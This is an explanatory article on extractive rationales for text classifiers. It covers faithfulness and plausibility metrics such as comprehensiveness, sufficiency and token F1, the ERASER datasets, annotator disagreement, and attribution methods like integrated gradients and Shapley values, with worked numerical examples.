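# Faithful and Plausible Extractive Rationales for Language Model Predictions

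## What is an extractive rationale, and how is it scored?

An extractive rationale is a set of words picked out of a text and presented as the reason a language model made its prediction about that text. If a model labels a film review positive, the rationale might be the single word "superb". Unlike explanations written as new prose by a person or the model, an extractive rationale only marks words already in the input. Researchers want it to be faithful, meaning that the marked words influenced the prediction, and plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. They also want to produce it without making the model worse at its task.

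### From importance scores to highlighted words

Most work on the subject deals with text classification, in which a model, called the task model, assigns each text one label from a short list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or true or false for a proposed answer to a question. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) formally describes the usual design, in which an encoder network such as BERT converts the tokens into vectors, and a small output layer converts the vectors into one raw score per label. The softmax function then rescales the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and researchers treat that probability as the model's confidence. Multiple-choice questions fit the same scheme, with the model scoring the question joined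 to each answer and choosing the highest-scoring answer.

The rationale extractor is a function that takes the task model, the text and the predicted label, and gives every token an importance score for how strongly it pushed the model towards that label. Some extractors are fixed formulas applied to a trained model. Others select words and pass only those to a second component, which makes the prediction. A third kind are networks trained jointly with a task model that still reads the whole text.

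Importance scores are continuous, but a word is either highlighted or not, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. The most common rule is top-k%, which highlights the k percent of words with the highest scores. With k at 20, a hundred-word text gets twenty highlighted words. Other rules highlight every word above a fixed score, or the highest-scoring unbroken run of words. Under any of these rules, the length of the rationale usually reflects the researcher's choice rather than a property of the model, and a word that is highlighted at 20 percent may not be at 10.

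### Why a user might want all three

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its prediction, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Many later papers repeat these definitions. To illustrate the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, that may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge then relies on reasons that had no part in the forecast.

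A faithful rationale is less useful when people can't understand it. Suppose a model turns down a loan application and the faithful rationale is a comma, the word "the" and half of a street name. An engineer could learn from this that the model relies on noise, but a loan officer could not use it to justify the refusal. In their survey *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) name healthcare, finance and law as fields where explanations need to be both faithful and understandable, because mistakes there have serious consequences.

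Task performance is how well the task model does its job, measured by accuracy or a similar score on test examples. It matters here only when explaining interferes with predicting. Chan and colleagues point out that an extractor added after training leaves the predictions unchanged. But training the task model to be explainable, or hiding part of the text from it, can make it less accurate, and in a hospital, better highlighting would not justify more wrong diagnoses.

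Jacovi and Goldberg argued that any explanation approximates the model's workings and therefore loses information, so a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They called for evaluating degrees of faithfulness instead, which requires a numerical measure.

### Scoring faithfulness

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons and compare them with the highlighted words. The usual scores test a consequence instead: if the words mattered, then deleting them should shake the prediction, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two formulas. Write x for the full text, r for the rationale, y for the label the model predicted on the full text, and p(y | x) for the probability it gave that label. Then:

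comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the rationale is removed from the input, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. The name "sufficiency" can be confusing, because a low score means the rationale is sufficient.

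An invented example shows the arithmetic. A model reads "the plot is dull but the acting is superb" and predicts positive. The extractor highlights "superb". Running the same model on the two masked inputs, that is, on the versions with words missing, gives these probabilities:

| Input | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| the plot is dull but the acting is superb | 0.90 |
| the plot is dull but the acting is | 0.35 |
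| superb | 0.84 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Both scores are good. They show that the model relied heavily on "superb" and that this word alone gives nearly the original confidence.

At 0.35 the model would answer "negative", but the score still uses the probability of "positive". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states explicitly in its restatement of comprehensiveness that the class stays fixed across the comparison. Neither formula uses the correct label. This matters because, as Jacovi and Goldberg insist, one should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

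The two scores can disagree, which is why both are used. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, treats comprehensiveness as a test of whether the evidence is necessary and sufficiency as a test of whether it is enough. Suppose only the first "superb" is highlighted in "superb cast, superb script". That word alone may be enough for a confident "positive", but deleting it changes little because the second "superb" remains, so the rationale scores well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness. If only "not" is highlighted in "the film is not bad", the scores can reverse, because deleting "not" could overturn the prediction, while "not" alone gives the model almost no information.

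A rationale that highlights the entire text also does well on both scores trivially, since its sufficiency is exactly zero and its comprehensiveness compares the full text with an empty one. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use this extreme case to show that neither score detects padding. Scores are therefore meaningful only at a stated rationale length. DeYoung and colleagues either cut every rationale to the average length that human annotators used on the same dataset, or compute the score at several lengths (the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens) and average the results. The second method, now more common, is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

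Suppose the extractor ranks "superb" first, "dull" second and "acting" third in the nine-word review. If we round up to whole words, the top 1, 5 and 10 percent each contain only "superb", the top 20 percent contains two words and the top 50 percent contains five. If the comprehensiveness values are 0.55 for the first three lengths and 0.40 for the last two, the average is 0.49. The last two are lower because deleting "dull" along with "superb" also removes evidence against the film, so the model's confidence partly recovers. (The formula in *ERASER* also includes a step with nothing deleted, where the fall is zero, so it divides by six and gives 0.41; Chan and colleagues report averages over the five lengths.) Averaging rewards an extractor for ordering the words well, not just for its first pick. On very short texts, though, several of the five lengths select the same words.

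Either score can be negative. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives an example of negative sufficiency: the words "the greatest family-oriented" from a film-review snippet led the model to assign a higher probability to "positive" than the whole snippet did, because the remaining words lowered that probability. The paper interprets a sufficiency of zero to mean that the surrounding text has no further effect, and a positive value as a measure of how much that text contributes. Negative comprehensiveness is odder, because it means that removing the rationale made the model more confident in its prediction.

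Readers comparing papers need to check whether higher or lower sufficiency is better. Carton and colleagues subtract the fall from one, which makes higher better for both scores and changes the sufficiency of "superb" from 0.06 to 0.94. They also propose rescaling each score against the model's output on an empty input, because a model strongly biased towards one label will predict it even when the input is empty. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which covers predicting the outcomes of human rights cases, uses these normalised scores. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) adapts comprehensiveness from words to entries in a patient's record. It masks one cited entry at a time and reports the fraction whose removal shifts the predicted probability by at least 0.10.

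The scores are still widely used, and a survey of large models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), presents them as the way to evaluate the faithfulness of rationales. DeYoung and colleagues, who proposed the scores, were more cautious and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question. Deleting words leaves broken sentences unlike the model's training data. This is one of several reasons to doubt that a fall in probability measures only faithfulness.

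### Scoring plausibility

Asking people directly whether a rationale convinces them is slow and expensive, so most studies instead compare the extractor's choice with a gold rationale, the words that human annotators marked as evidence for the correct label. *Lost in Interpretation* calls this comparison "span agreement" rather than "plausibility", because overlapping with someone's highlighting is not the same as persuading them. The distinction is fair, though most of the literature uses the overlap as a stand-in for plausibility.

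For a finished highlight the standard measure is token F1. Suppose the annotators marked "acting" and "superb" in the review, and the extractor highlighted only "superb". Precision is the share of highlighted words that are in the gold rationale, here one out of one, or 1. Recall is the share of gold words that the extractor found, here one out of two, or 0.5. F1 combines them as twice their product divided by their sum:

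token F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

The highlight that scored so well on faithfulness gets a middling score on plausibility because the annotators counted the thing being praised as part of the evidence, while the model's prediction in this example hardly depended on it. The lower score doesn't reflect a fault in the extractor.

Token F1 depends on the cut-off, as the faithfulness scores do. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids this by using the importance scores directly. It tracks precision and recall as the cut-off is lowered one word at a time. With the ranking "superb", "dull", "acting", the first word gives precision 1 at recall 0.5. The second word is not in the gold rationale, so precision drops to 0.5. The third completes the gold rationale, giving precision 2/3 at recall 1. Each gold word accounts for half of the recall, so a simple version of the area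 is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83. If "acting" had ranked above "dull", the area would have been 1. Papers often report AUPRC on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Where the gold rationales come from

Marking evidence began as a way to train better classifiers, not to explain them. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film. They built "contrast examples" from each review by deleting a highlighted phrase, and trained a classifier to be less sure of its answer on these than on the original, which forced it to depend on the highlighted phrases. Accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, but marking the phrases roughly doubled the annotation time for most annotators. Comprehensiveness, a later score, uses the same deletion to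 check whether a model already depends on the highlighted phrases.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) had the model find the rationale instead of people. The model learned, without human highlighting, to pick a short, coherent piece of text that was enough on its own to predict the answer. For a beer review that gives five stars for appearance, the target would be a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In neural models, the requirement that the selected words suffice for the prediction comes largely from this paper.

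By 2019, researchers had various extractors but had tested them on different data with different measures. To make them comparable, DeYoung and colleagues built the ERASER benchmark (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), which puts seven existing datasets with human rationales into one format and pairs them with the scores described above. Later work repeatedly uses four of these datasets: Movies, CoS-E, MultiRC and e-SNLI. The other three cover clinical trial reports, yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, and fact-checking. Chan and colleagues, among others, also use SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), which is not part of ERASER.

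| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average document length (tokens) | Share of text marked | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Is a film-review snippet positive or negative? | 6,920 | 19 | 35% | accuracy |
| Movies | Is a full film review positive or negative? | 1,600 | 774 | 9% | macro F1 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a commonsense question is right? | 8,733 | 28 | 27% | accuracy |
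| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true? | 24,029 | 303 | 17% | macro F1 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail, contradict or leave open another? | 549,309 | 16 | 27% | macro F1 |

Macro F1 in the last column scores the task model's labels, averaged over the classes, and is unrelated to token F1. The length and share figures come from Carton and colleagues for SST and from *ERASER* for the other datasets.

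The gold rationales differ in kind as well as in length. In MultiRC they are whole sentences, so even words like "the" and "of" count as part of the correct highlight. In e-SNLI the rules depended on the label. Annotators had to mark at least one word in both sentences for a contradiction, and could mark words only in the second sentence for a neutral pair. Annotators of Movies were told not to look for every piece of evidence. When DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in a sample of those reviews, the highlights covered 19 percent of the text, compared with 7 percent in the validation data, which was annotated under the original instructions. An extractor therefore loses precision when it selects good evidence that the first annotators skipped.

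People do not fully agree with one another either. On the four ERASER datasets in the table, the token F1 between individual annotators and the reference highlighting ranged from about 0.65 for CoS-E to 0.80 for Movies and e-SNLI, so an extractor that reaches 0.75 does about as well as a person.

Chance-level scores differ between datasets. DeYoung and colleagues gave tokens random importance scores and computed the usual measures. AUPRC was 0.19 on MultiRC and 0.59 on CoS-E, so a result of 0.55 would be well above chance on MultiRC but below chance on CoS-E. The averaged sufficiency of random orderings varied just as much, from 0.08 on MultiRC to 0.49 on e-SNLI. An extractor's score on one dataset is therefore of little use in predicting how it would rank on another.

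Carton and colleagues derived the rationales for SST by rule, not from human highlighting. SST's annotators had rated the sentiment of every phrase in each snippet, from single words up to the whole snippet. The rule includes a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it. This captures all the strongly worded passages, which is a sensible guess at what a reader would mark. But a high AUPRC on SST shows agreement with the rule, and only indirectly with what people would find convincing.

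## Why do faithfulness and plausibility pull apart?

Some models depend on words that no reader would accept as evidence, so a faithful rationale for their predictions will seem implausible.

### Why people cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness. They argue that people want an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its prediction, so they have nothing to check the explanation against. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct rationales for an extractor to learn from. When people grade a rationale, they judge how well it fits their own idea of how to do the task, which is plausibility.

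The same objection applies to a seemingly more objective test, which measures whether highlights help users tell a model's good predictions from its bad ones. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the more plausible highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model works. Better decisions show only that plausible highlights tend to accompany correct predictions.

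This argument shows that people's approval of a rationale is no evidence that it is faithful. It does not establish whether the rationales people approve of are usually unfaithful, because that depends on the model.

### A model that relies on the byline

Suppose a film site trains a sentiment classifier on its archive of reviews, in which a critic called Pellow dislikes almost everything. The name predicts the label well, so the model learns to rely on it. Researchers call this a shortcut, a pattern that works on the training data but has little to do with the task. Given the review "Pellow: the plot drags and the jokes fall flat", the model predicts "negative" with probability 0.95. Annotators have marked "drags" and "fall flat" as evidence that the review is negative. The table gives invented scores for three possible highlights, and for one from a second model that doesn't use bylines.

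| What the model relies on | Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Token F1 | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the byline | Pellow | 0.55 | 0 | yes | no |
| the byline | drags, fall flat | 0.02 | 1 | no | yes |
| the byline | the, and | 0.01 | 0 | no | no |
| the criticism | drags, fall flat | 0.60 | 1 | yes | yes |

"Pellow" is the faithful rationale for the byline model, because removing the name lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.40. But it looks absurd, so a reader who doesn't know about the shortcut may conclude that the extractor is broken, when it has exposed the fault in the model. Highlighting "drags" and "fall flat" would falsely reassure the same reader. The prediction barely depended on those words, and the model will probably still predict "negative" when Pellow reviews a film positively. Highlighting "the" and "and" is useless but does little harm, since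 nobody would act on it.

Only the rationale in the last row is both faithful and plausible, and it is for a different model's prediction. No extractor could find such a rationale for the byline model on this review, because the word that moved the prediction is not one that people accept as a reason.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives a more troubling example. A fictional reviewer enjoys a film about the history of Iran and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The model wrongly predicts "negative" because it associates the word "Iran" with bad reviews, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the prediction. But its extractor learned from human highlights, and people avoid naming a country as their reason, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The reader sees a forgivable overreaction to that word and doesn't learn about the model's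 prejudice.

### When the two coincide

A rationale can be both faithful and plausible when the model relies on the evidence people would use and needs roughly as much of it as people mark. This condition fails when the model uses a shortcut or when the evidence is something missing from the text. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments that Carton and colleagues examined, annotators highlighted personal attacks. A harmless comment contains none, so its human rationale is often empty, and a highlight cannot show that the absence of insults was the reason.

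Lu and Ma (2024) conclude in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* that an extractor can pursue both faithfulness and plausibility at once. They compared six attribution methods, which use fixed formulas to score each word's importance, on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for film sentiment, the intent behind a user's request, and the topic of a newsgroup post. They used GPT-4's word rankings in place of an expert's, after checking that its rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.86 with one researcher's. Shapley values and LIME, which alter the input and measure how the output changes, did best overall on faithfulness. They also agreed well with GPT-4, sharing over 60 percent of the top four words on the sentiment and intent data.

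The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because those texts averaged seven to nine words, so two random picks of four words would already share about half. The correlation with GPT-4 over the full rankings was weak, and each test set had fewer than 200 texts. The longer newsgroup posts provide better evidence. Deleting the words GPT-4 chose lowered the BERT classifier's confidence by 0.58, even though GPT-4 had no access to the classifier. The drop was 0.89 with Shapley values but only 0.22 with integrated gradients, which does use the classifier's internals. On tasks with obvious keywords, then, a classifier often relies on the words a person would pick. This need not hold on other tasks, and a later evaluation, ICE, found almost no correlation between faithfulness and agreement with human highlights.

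### What a gold rationale leaves out

Gold rationales are a flawed measure of plausibility because annotators mark evidence for the correct label, while an extractor has to explain the label the model predicted. Take the snippet "brilliant cast, dreary film", with the correct label "negative" and the gold rationale "dreary". If a model predicts "positive" because of "brilliant", the faithful rationale is "brilliant", and its token F1 is 0. To score 1, an extractor would have to highlight "dreary", which is evidence against the prediction it should explain. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that gold labels bring in people's beliefs about what the model should do.

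Giving annotators the label in advance can distort human rationales too. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Dissonance to Insights* that experts in earlier legal datasets marked support for a known outcome, even if they would have decided the case differently. They instead asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcome themselves and mark the facts behind their prediction. The specialists annotated 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with a separate rationale for each right that the applicant said the state had violated, 76 in all.

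The two experts agreed poorly. Xu and colleagues measured agreement word by word with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The mean was 0.24, with values from −0.03 to 0.56. Much of the disagreement came from the task itself. Mean kappa was 0.09 where the court's database had left out the allegation in question, usually a secondary one, and 0.28 elsewhere. Agreement also fell as the statement of facts grew longer. Surprisingly, the experts agreed more on which words to select when they predicted different outcomes, apparently because they picked the same facts and interpreted them differently.

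A rationale can match the words a person highlighted without matching their reason for choosing a label. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), three annotators highlighted the same two words, "simile" and "metaphor", but each gave a different label. Other annotators agreed on the label but highlighted different words.

Agreement depends on the task and on how researchers collect the highlights. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, at 0.84 for film sentiment, 0.64 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and 0.46 for hate speech. For sentiment and grammar, two people checked rationales that a language model had written, which probably makes agreement easier. An earlier sentiment study found an alpha of 0.3 on highlights, although its annotators agreed almost perfectly on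 the labels.

Benchmarks usually hide disagreement between annotators by taking a majority vote. If one of three annotators marks a word, a majority vote drops it, while a "soft" rationale keeps it with a weight of one third. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained hate speech classifiers on both kinds of rationale and argue that softer versions generally work better, but their results are mixed. With one training method, the soft version raised AUPRC from 0.75 to 0.80 on English posts but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.81 on Portuguese comments, where token F1 fell further, from 0.75 to 0.66.

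### Models given only the human highlights

Even a rationale that every annotator endorsed might not be enough for a model to reach the same prediction. Carton and colleagues tested this by computing faithfulness scores for human rationales on six datasets, using logistic regression, random forests, a recurrent network, and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five of the six datasets the human highlights preserved its predictions less well than they preserved those of logistic regression or random forests, which are older and simpler. The highlights' comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa than for these simple models. Deleting the highlights lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average and had far less effect on the simple models.

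Some failures came from the annotators' highlights. One text described the album *No Way Out*, and the model had to check a claim about its release year. The human highlight omitted the album's title, and without it the model's confidence in its answer fell sharply. In a comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, so deleting the highlight changed almost nothing. Other failures came from the model. In a pair of sentences where a man "sits" on a couch and is "laying" on it, annotators marked only those two verbs, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction but were not enough for the model.

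A fall in confidence can also mislead about accuracy. When Carton and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the highlighted text, its accuracy fell sharply on e-SNLI but rose on MultiRC, where the highlights are whole sentences. Retraining the model on highlighted text alone improved its accuracy on such text in four of the six datasets, and in three of those four the retrained model beat the one that had the full text. So the highlights had seemed insufficient partly because the model wasn't used to seeing them alone. By this standard, the human rationales did well on MultiRC, FEVER and Movies but poorly on SST and the Wikipedia comments. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers can't simply treat human rationales as a gold standard.

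Kamp and colleagues found the same dependence on the model in newer systems. Across their tasks, BERT generally lost confidence when it had only the human rationale, while ModernBERT, a more recent model of similar size, generally gained confidence. An extractor that copied the annotators perfectly could therefore get a good faithfulness score on one model and a bad one on another. When they trained models to concentrate on the human highlights, rationales with good sufficiency scores did not reliably improve classification.

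### What legal experts rejected

Overlap scores don't measure how a qualified reader would react to a machine's highlights. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* tested this using a classifier that predicts, with an F1 of 0.77, whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Two methods extracted rationales from the classifier. MaRC searches for a compact set of passages that preserves the prediction when kept and weakens it when removed. ISR tries several scoring formulas on each case and keeps the one whose chosen words change the output most when deleted.

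The expert study covered ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on the right to private and family life. Expert A, who knew that the Court had found a violation, read the facts and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then saw only the passages extracted by MaRC, ISR and Expert A in turn, and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one. Four lawyers had developed the criteria on twelve pilot decisions.

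Nine of ISR's ten sets of passages and seven of MaRC's failed on both counts. Expert B mainly complained that they made no sense. Many were scraps such as "stated that, based", stray dates, or clauses cut off just before the important fact. From *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, ISR produced 25 fragments, including "for the flat ." and "gift . b . annulment", which Expert B dismissed as random words. Expert A had marked whole paragraphs that described the events in order. Over the ten cases, Expert A marked 91 passages, compared with MaRC's 168, and they contained fewer words in total than MaRC's.

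MaRC nonetheless scored well on faithfulness. Its normalised scores, where higher is better, were 0.78 for comprehensiveness and 0.61 for sufficiency, compared with 0.45 and 0.25 for random highlighting. ISR scored 0.62 for comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency score of 0.28 was hardly better than random. The gap between faithfulness scores and expert opinion is therefore clearest for MaRC, though its longer rationales may have helped its scores.

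The test used only ten cases and one assessor, and it was harsh because a lawyer using such a tool would see the highlights inside the document. The verdict also doesn't show whether the classifier relies on legally irrelevant text or on relevant facts that the extractors cut into unreadable pieces. Xu and colleagues give some reason to suspect the classifiers. Across six models, agreement between the words scored as most important and the experts' highlights had a kappa of 0.09 to 0.12, about half the level between the two experts. Giving the models the text of the relevant article improved their predictions but barely changed that agreement. A poor extractor could be partly to blame here too, because all the importance scores came from integrated gradients.

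The legal study is also relevant to using GPT-4 in place of an expert. Of three open language models asked to repeat Expert B's judgements, the best reached a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency, but the confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.71 makes this agreement too uncertain for the model to replace a lawyer.

### Is plausibility a goal or a hazard?

Many researchers treat plausibility as a goal in its own right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) lists it beside faithfulness and usefulness as a quality every explanation needs, because users must understand an explanation before they can decide whether to rely on the model. The fragments from *Malayevy* support this view, since a lawyer could do nothing with them even if they were perfectly faithful.

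The opposing view is that plausibility earns the model trust it may not deserve. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that persuasion is a goal of the person giving an explanation, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision. These interests conflict when a system pursues plausibility, most seriously when the prediction is wrong and the user needs to notice. The paper calls the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue" and argues for explanations that people can understand correctly, so that they can judge the model's reasons for themselves. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, similarly argues that when language models are used to explain human choices, a system that predicts a choice and then adds a persuasive story can look just like one that has found the cause.

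The two sides disagree partly because they use "plausibility" differently. Sun uses it to mean that people can understand the explanation, while the critics use it to mean that the explanation convinces them. "Pellow" is easy to understand but not at all convincing, which is what an editor checking the byline model needs. Token F1 can't separate the two properties, but asking users directly, as Chan and colleagues did for jointly trained rationales, can get closer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the right balance depends on the use, and that research on large language models currently gives too much weight to plausibility.

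The effect of training for plausibility also depends on which component it changes. If developers train only the extractor to imitate human highlights, the rationale will omit "Pellow" even though the model still uses the name. If the training also makes the model rely on "drags" and "fall flat", highlighting those words becomes faithful.

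## How well do attribution algorithms explain a trained model?

Attribution algorithms are fixed formulas that learn nothing from people. They score the words of a text using a trained model's gradients or its response to altered versions of the text. Because they run after training, they don't change the model's accuracy, which stayed at 93.81 percent with each of the four formulas that Chan and colleagues applied to their film-review classifier. But the formulas differ in how faithful their scores are and how long they take to compute.

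### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Each token's vector, called its embedding, holds several hundred numbers, and software can compute a gradient for each one. Adding up the results within a token gives one score per token. Write F(x) for the probability of the predicted label, and xᵢ for one number in the input. The two simplest formulas are:

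gradient score = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

input times gradient = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the second formula gives each feature's exact contribution. In a neural network it can be badly wrong, because a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the formula assigns x no contribution, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same can happen when a classifier is almost certain of its answer. Slightly changing "superb" barely moves a probability of 0.99, even if deleting the word would change the prediction.

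### Integrated gradients

To get around the flat region, Sundararajan and colleagues start from a neutral baseline x′, move in a straight line to the real input, and average the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. For text, the baseline is a sequence of all-zero embeddings. No real word has such an embedding, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

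For example, let F = x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), so that F rises from 0 to 2. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 2 at the input, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, which is 1. Input times gradient therefore gives 1 × 2 = 2 for x₁ and 2 × 1 = 2 for x₂. The total is 4, twice the actual change in F.

Integrated gradients instead averages the gradients along the whole path. At each point (α, 2α), the gradients are 2α and α, which average 1 and 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying these averages by the change in each input, 1 and 2, gives both inputs a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, the change in F. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds for nearly all neural networks.

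Software can't evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so it averages the gradient at a few points. The original method places each point at the right-hand end of its step. With three steps, α is 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which average 2/3 rather than 1/2. Each input then scores 1.33, and the total is 2.67. One step gives a total of 4, the same as input times gradient, and fifty steps give 2.04. Midpoints would give the correct total of 2 here, so the error depends on where the points lie as well as how many there are.

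Integrated gradients is well regarded largely because it satisfies axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues think any attribution should meet. If the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output changes, that feature must get a nonzero score. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores, whatever their internal design. Among methods that follow a single path, only integrated gradients meets these conditions together with completeness, linearity and equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cautions that each uniqueness proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

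### Deleting words

The other family of attribution algorithms needs no gradients, only the ability to run the model on altered text. Occlusion is the simplest. It deletes one word at a time and records the fall in probability:

occlusion score of word i = F(x) − F(x without i)

This takes one run of the model per word. The scores are also misleading when the effect of one word depends on another. In the example above, setting either input to zero removes the whole output, so each scores 2 and the total is again 4. Scores can also be too low, as in "superb cast, superb script", where both uses of "superb" may score near zero.

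Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share costs or winnings fairly, deal with this by adding the words back in every possible order:

Shapley score of word i = average over all orders of [F(words before i, plus i) − F(words before i)]

For x₁ × x₂, whichever input is added second gets the full credit of 2, so each input averages 1 over the two orders. Integrated gradients agrees with Shapley values here, but not always. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

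Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most texts. Many orders of adding words share the same partial texts, but the number of partial texts doubles with each word and exceeds a million at twenty words. Researchers instead sample orders at random, and each order still takes one model run per word.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes random groups of words, runs the model on each damaged text, and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which words remain. The fitted weights are the importance scores. If z lists the words that remain, with 1 for kept and 0 for deleted, LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

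Σ π(z) × (F(text z) − w · z)²

where π(z) gives more influence to texts that closely resemble the original. The table applies all these formulas to x₁ × x₂.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total (true change: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Input times gradient | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
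| Occlusion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally, with a constant term | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### How many steps are enough?

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the true change, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires another pass through the network. Chan and colleagues measured the benefit of the extra passes on SST, the film-review snippets, using the same trained classifiers throughout.

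| Steps | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AUPRC | Time relative to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.258 | 49.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 55.9 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.265 | 0.199 | 57.7 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.271 | 0.197 | 58.3 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.278 | 0.195 | 58.6 | 237 |

Most of the improvement comes by 10 steps and nearly all of it by 50. Going from 50 to 1,000 steps raises comprehensiveness by only 0.013, which is less than the variation between training runs. The totals converge more slowly than the scores in the table, so ranking the words well evidently takes less precision than getting the total right. At 50 steps, the totals still differed from the true change in output by 2.89 on average, compared with 8.07 at three steps (presumably in raw scores, since a probability can't change by more than 1).

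Chan and colleagues used three steps to compute integrated gradients in their main experiments, instead of their software's default of fifty. Several of the methods they compared compute integrated gradients during training, where fifty steps per example would have been too slow. Their comparison with learned extractors therefore uses a much weaker version of integrated gradients than is possible.

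With three steps, integrated gradients had worse comprehensiveness and worse sufficiency than the plain gradient on all five of Chan and colleagues' datasets, though some of the margins were tiny. On MultiRC, the plain gradient's comprehensiveness was 0.222 against 0.162, and its sufficiency was 0.120 against 0.222. Ten steps were enough to reverse the order on SST. The axioms apply to the exact integral, so a crude approximation can lose the advantage they are supposed to bring.

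### Why the match with human highlights is low

On long texts, attribution scores often match gold rationales no better than chance. Chance-level AUPRC is roughly the share of words that annotators marked, about 17 on MultiRC and 9 on Movies. The four formulas Chan and colleagues tested scored 18.5 to 22.3 on MultiRC and 8.7 to 13.3 on Movies. On SST, however, the plain gradient scored 58.9, compared with 44.9 for random scores.

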